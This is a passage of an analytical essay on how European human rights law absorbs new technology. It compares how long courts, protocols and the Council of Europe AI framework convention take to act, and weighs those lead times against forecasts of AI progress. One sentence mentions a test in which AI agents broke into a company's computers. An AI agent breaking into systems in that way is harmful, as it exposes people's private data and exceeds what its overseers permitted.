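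An early law can also cover the wrong technology. A company can estimate someone's mood from their face, voice or typing without recording any brain signals. If judges read the Chilean amendment narrowly, it protects a rough signal from a headset that few people own but not the much richer information from the phones that nearly everyone carries. Muller's proposed right to psychological integrity would suit this problem better because it is based on how profiling affects people rather than on which device is used.

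Waiting can also do harm, as the tissue samples show. If companies collect brain recordings for ten years and someone then finds a way to detect depression in them, a new law can order deletion but cannot recover copies already sold. By contrast, Europe lost little by waiting on legal status for electronic persons, because victims could still claim from manufacturers and operators, though proving fault was sometimes hard. Whether people can undo harm done before the law changes therefore matters more than how advanced the technology is.

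The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long a false one, because people can change rules once they know more. That argument holds for regulations and statutes, but less well for constitutions, which are harder to amend, and it fails when the harm is irreversible. Chile could have used an ordinary statute to require specific consent for brain recordings and grant a right to have them deleted, and left its constitution unchanged until someone found a harm that existing rights did not cover.

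## How European human rights law takes in new technology, and how long it takes

Chile's senators needed only their own Congress to amend the constitution. Europe's main list of rights, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, is a treaty that binds 46 states, so it takes longer to amend. European human rights law has still taken in new technology in three ways: judges have applied the old wording to new facts, governments have added a protocol (a supplement to an existing treaty) against a single technology, and governments have negotiated a new treaty.

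The routes differ in speed, which matters to anyone who hopes to wait for a warning about general AI. A fair comparison measures the time from the event or official decision that started the process to the point when somebody has to obey the result.

### Reading the Convention in present-day conditions

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, the home and correspondence. Its drafters could not have foreseen DNA databases, because scientists did not work out the structure of DNA until 1953. In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), a case about the birching of a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man, the European Court of Human Rights called the Convention a "living instrument" that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions. Under this approach, which lawyers call evolving interpretation, the court applies the unchanged wording of a right to situations its drafters never considered.

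In January 2001, British police arrested an 11-year-old boy for attempted robbery and took his fingerprints and a DNA sample. A court acquitted him, but the police kept both. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the Strasbourg judges held unanimously that keeping such data indefinitely for people without a conviction violated Article 8. They gave some weight to a speculative harm, accepting that genetic information might later affect people's private lives in ways nobody could yet predict. But the police already held the boy's sample, and the judges knew whose privacy was at stake. The judgment came nearly eight years after the arrest, and new British rules on deleting the data took effect almost five years after that.

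A case about AI went faster. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online and apparently used facial recognition to identify him and then to find him on the metro a week later. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), three years and ten months after his arrest, the court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Convention, so he was unlikely to benefit from the judgment.

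The court can be much slower when it has to change its mind. In *Rees v United Kingdom* (1986), it held that the British government did not have to give transgender people new birth certificates, but should keep the law under review "having regard particularly to scientific and societal developments". The government did very little to review it, and the court did not find a violation until *Christine Goodwin v United Kingdom* (2002), 16 years later. The judges in *Rees* had asked for something close to the monitoring that Muller wanted, but they set no deadline or indicator.

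Reinterpretation needs no new text or ratification. Its great drawback is that it cannot begin until a technology has affected someone, who must usually go through the national courts first. The committee for which Muller wrote her report considered this route in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2021) on a possible AI treaty. It thought judges might well read some AI-related rights into the existing ones, but that a protocol would be clearer because it would not have to wait for a suitable case to reach an overburdened court. The committee knew of no relevant AI case before the court at the time, although Glukhin had already applied.

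### A ban on human cloning within a year

In February 1997, newspapers reported that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Until then, many biologists had thought this impossible in mammals. Six weeks later, the Council of Europe opened its new convention on biology and medicine, the Oviedo Convention, for signature. The convention did not mention cloning, so governments added a protocol that prohibits any attempt to create "a human being genetically identical to another human being". The protocol opened for signature on 12 January 1998, less than 11 months after the news about Dolly. It entered into force on 1 March 2001, four years after the news.

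The governments acted before any harm had occurred, since nobody had cloned a human being. But Dolly had shown that the method worked in a mammal, which made human cloning far less speculative. She in effect served as a trigger for action, although no official had named such an event in advance.

The protocol was unusually easy to agree on because one sentence could describe the forbidden act, almost every government opposed it, and no large industry depended on it. Governments could also attach the protocol to a parent treaty that they had spent about seven years preparing. A ban on general AI would have none of the first three advantages. People disagree about what general AI is and whether it would be bad, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of euros a year on the technology that might lead to it.

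Moving quickly also meant that the protocol covered fewer states. A state can ratify it only if it also ratifies the Oviedo Convention, and neither Germany nor the United Kingdom, where the scientists had made Dolly, has signed either treaty.

### The AI convention: seven years and one ratification

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted a recommendation on AI and human rights in April 2017. On 11 September 2019, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, told an ad hoc committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The committee finished the study in December 2020 and proposed the main elements of a treaty a year later. A successor committee then negotiated the text with all 46 member states, the EU and 11 states from outside Europe or with observer status, including the United States and Japan.

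The Committee of Ministers adopted the result, a framework convention on AI, on 17 May 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, almost exactly five years after the mandate. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to carry them out. According to the earlier feasibility study, individuals generally cannot rely on such a treaty in court until their own parliament passes further legislation.

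The EU signed on the first day but took 20 months to ratify. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) began the formal procedure in June 2025. The European Parliament consented in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May.

The convention is not yet in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The Dutch government's treaty record on Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. That ratification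 was by the EU, which does not count towards the required three because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe.

None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three Council of Europe member states still needed will probably have to come from the 15 others that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature, although a Council of Europe leaflet includes all the G7 countries among the signatories.

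If four more states, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, more than seven and a half years after the mandate. That date is optimistic. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister said the country still had to analyse the convention and bring its own law into line, according to the news site Meta.mk.

### What became of Muller's request for monitoring

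The committee adopted a good deal from Muller in its feasibility study, including her proposed right to physical, psychological and moral integrity and her idea of red lines, but it seems to have left out paragraph 79. The committee did not discuss general AI or ask anyone to watch for it in the chapters on the risks of AI, the gaps in existing law and the possible forms of a treaty.

Some of the reasoning behind the paragraph survived. The committee recommended a precautionary approach where a system poses a significant risk and nobody can be sure the harm would be reversible. It also wanted states to review risks regularly and to consider restricting, or if necessary banning, applications whose risks are significant or unknown. These recommendations all concern particular systems in particular settings, so an official could follow them without asking how close general AI is.

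The subject came up again in June 2026, in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly by the Italian politician Deborah Bergamini (2026). She proposed a resolution asking states to fund foresight and research on new AI, so that they could regulate it when necessary, and to consider a moratorium on developing "super" AI, which would surpass human abilities. She named no indicator that would show such a system getting closer. She also described all current AI as narrow, meaning limited to specific tasks, which was reasonable in 2018 but is hard to defend now. Anyone who began monitoring from that description would already have missed one of the main changes since Muller wrote.

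### How the convention could deal with surprises

The drafters of the AI convention expected AI to create challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting", according to the official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). They therefore defined an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general AI would fit this definition, so nobody would have to settle what general intelligence is before applying the treaty to it.

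The convention requires governments to protect existing human rights at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, but creates no new rights. According to the explanatory report, which is not a binding interpretation, Article 4 also requires governments to review their human rights law and ensure it is sufficient for "the evolving artificial intelligence landscape". This is the closest the treaty comes to Muller's purpose, and it resembles the duty to re-examine laws that German judges described in the Kalkar case. But the treaty sets no deadline for this review and does not specify what governments must measure.

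Article 16 requires governments to ensure that someone identifies, assesses and reduces the risks of AI systems, both beforehand and as the systems or their surroundings change. The assessment should consider how severe, likely, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Each government must also assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for any use of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because each government makes that judgment itself, one that finds no incompatible uses doesn't have to consider a ban. The drafters wanted every ban to come with a review procedure, so that a government could lift it once the risk had fallen.

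Once the convention is in force, representatives of the states that have ratified it will meet as the Conference of the Parties. They will examine how well states are carrying out the convention, exchange information about important technological developments and consider whether to amend or supplement the text. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every party, so a single state can block it.

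A protocol is easier, since it binds only the states that ratify it. The feasibility study recommended considering a general treaty with later protocols, modelled on the Oviedo Convention and its cloning protocol. If the AI convention enters into force, governments that want to respond to a new danger will at least have a treaty to which they can add a protocol.

### HUDERIA

The committee that negotiated the convention has also written HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems. Assessors first study the context, including the system's purpose, how its developers built it, and how many people it will affect and for how long. They then consult the people affected, judge the likely harm to their rights and plan how to reduce it.

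Most of the questions in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) are practical. In its examples, a chatbot that a small charity uses to advise survivors of domestic violence counts as small in scale, while an identity system that controls more than 50 million people's access to benefits counts as very large. Assessors must also ask whether anyone has tested the underlying technique for a similar purpose. If not, they should treat the lack of precedent as a risk in itself and look for extra protection, such as a review by independent experts or a supervised trial.

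That advice would be useful for an unfamiliar kind of AI. But HUDERIA is voluntary, and the Council of Europe does not consider it a way to implement the convention. It also starts from a system that somebody intends to build or use for a known purpose, so it is a poor way to notice a danger before anyone has such a plan.

### Companies, security services and laboratories

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. Norway chose the first option, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. Ukraine chose the second. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova links the convention's handling of public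 and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it. Giving states this choice weakens the convention as a response to general AI, because private companies are building the most capable systems.

States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though other human rights treaties still apply to security services. The convention does not cover national defence at all, so an army that built a general AI would have no duties under it.

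The convention exempts research and development until a system is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception might cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, since agents that break into a company's computers can expose people's private data. It would not have helped in that case, because OpenAI is an American company and the United States has signed but not ratified the convention.

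### Whether any of this is a trigger

No part of the AI convention is a trigger in the strict sense. Each government decides for itself whether the condition that would require it to consider a ban has been met. The deadline for a state's first report depends on when it joined, not on what AI can do by then. The Conference of the Parties may discuss a new development, but no finding about AI obliges it to change anything.

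The Oviedo Convention is slightly stricter. Article 32 required a committee to examine the treaty within five years of its entry into force, "in order to monitor scientific developments", and then to choose the intervals for further examinations. The committee therefore has to examine the treaty periodically, although an alarming discovery would not oblige it to do so sooner. After the gene-editing method CRISPR made it much easier to alter human embryos, the committee re-examined the treaty's ban on heritable changes to the human genome and concluded in 2021 that the rule needed clarification but no amendment. A similar clause in the AI convention would have preserved much of what Muller asked for.

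### When work would have to begin

The cloning protocol prohibits an act, whereas Muller also considered new rights that people could invoke. Protocol 12 to the European Convention on Human Rights is a better precedent for those rights, because it contains a general ban on discrimination and lets people complain to the court in Strasbourg. It entered into force seven years after the mandate.

| Instrument | Starting point | Opened for signature | In force |
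|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning protocol | February 1997, news of Dolly | January 1998 | March 2001, after 4 years |
| Protocol 12 | March 1998, mandate to draft it | November 2000 | April 2005, after 7 years |
| Oviedo Convention | June 1990, request by justice ministers | April 1997 | December 1999, after 9½ years |
| AI convention | September 2019, mandate | September 2024 | Not by October 2026, after 7 years |

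By the Thames planners' rule, the latest start date is the date of need minus the lead time and any safety margin. If people needed a new right by 2034 and it took seven years, as Protocol 12 did, work would have to begin by 2027. A two-year margin would move that deadline to 2025, which has already passed.

If AI progresses faster than expected, the right will be needed sooner. Suppose an official at the end of 2026 expects AI to reach the level that makes the right necessary in eight years, at the end of 2034. If progress is twice as fast as she assumed, which was METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, AI will reach that level in four years, in 2030. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, which was METR's figure with other companies' models included, it will take 5.7 years, until 2032.

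| Route | Lead time | Latest start if needed by 2034 | By 2032 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | 4 to 8 years | 2026 to 2030 | 2024 to 2028 | 2022 to 2026 |
| Protocol on one technology, with a parent treaty ready | 4 years | 2030 | 2028 | 2026 |
| New right in a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights | 7 years | 2027 | 2025 | 2023 |
| New framework treaty | about 8 years | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |

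For a court judgment, the technology must already have affected someone by the start date, so this route is useless against a harm that nobody could survive or reverse. For the other routes, the dates understate the delay, because a treaty enters into force once the first few states have ratified it. Protocol 12, for example, took effect more than twenty years ago but binds fewer than half of the Council of Europe's members.

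Governments can save some of this time by preparing a text in advance. Protocol 12 took two years and eight months to draft and adopt, and ratification took another four years and five months. At that pace, governments with a finished text could wait until 2029 to start ratification and still have a right in force by 2034. If they needed it by 2030, starting ratification in 2026 would already be too late, because it would last until 2031. This estimate rests on one protocol, and parliaments might ratify faster in an obvious emergency.

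National parliaments can legislate quickly. In November 2001, a High Court judge in London ruled that Britain's law on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, although the United Kingdom had never signed the cloning protocol. The statute could not stop anyone from doing this in another country, and a later Parliament could repeal it, but it was in force while most European governments had still not ratified the ban they had negotiated.
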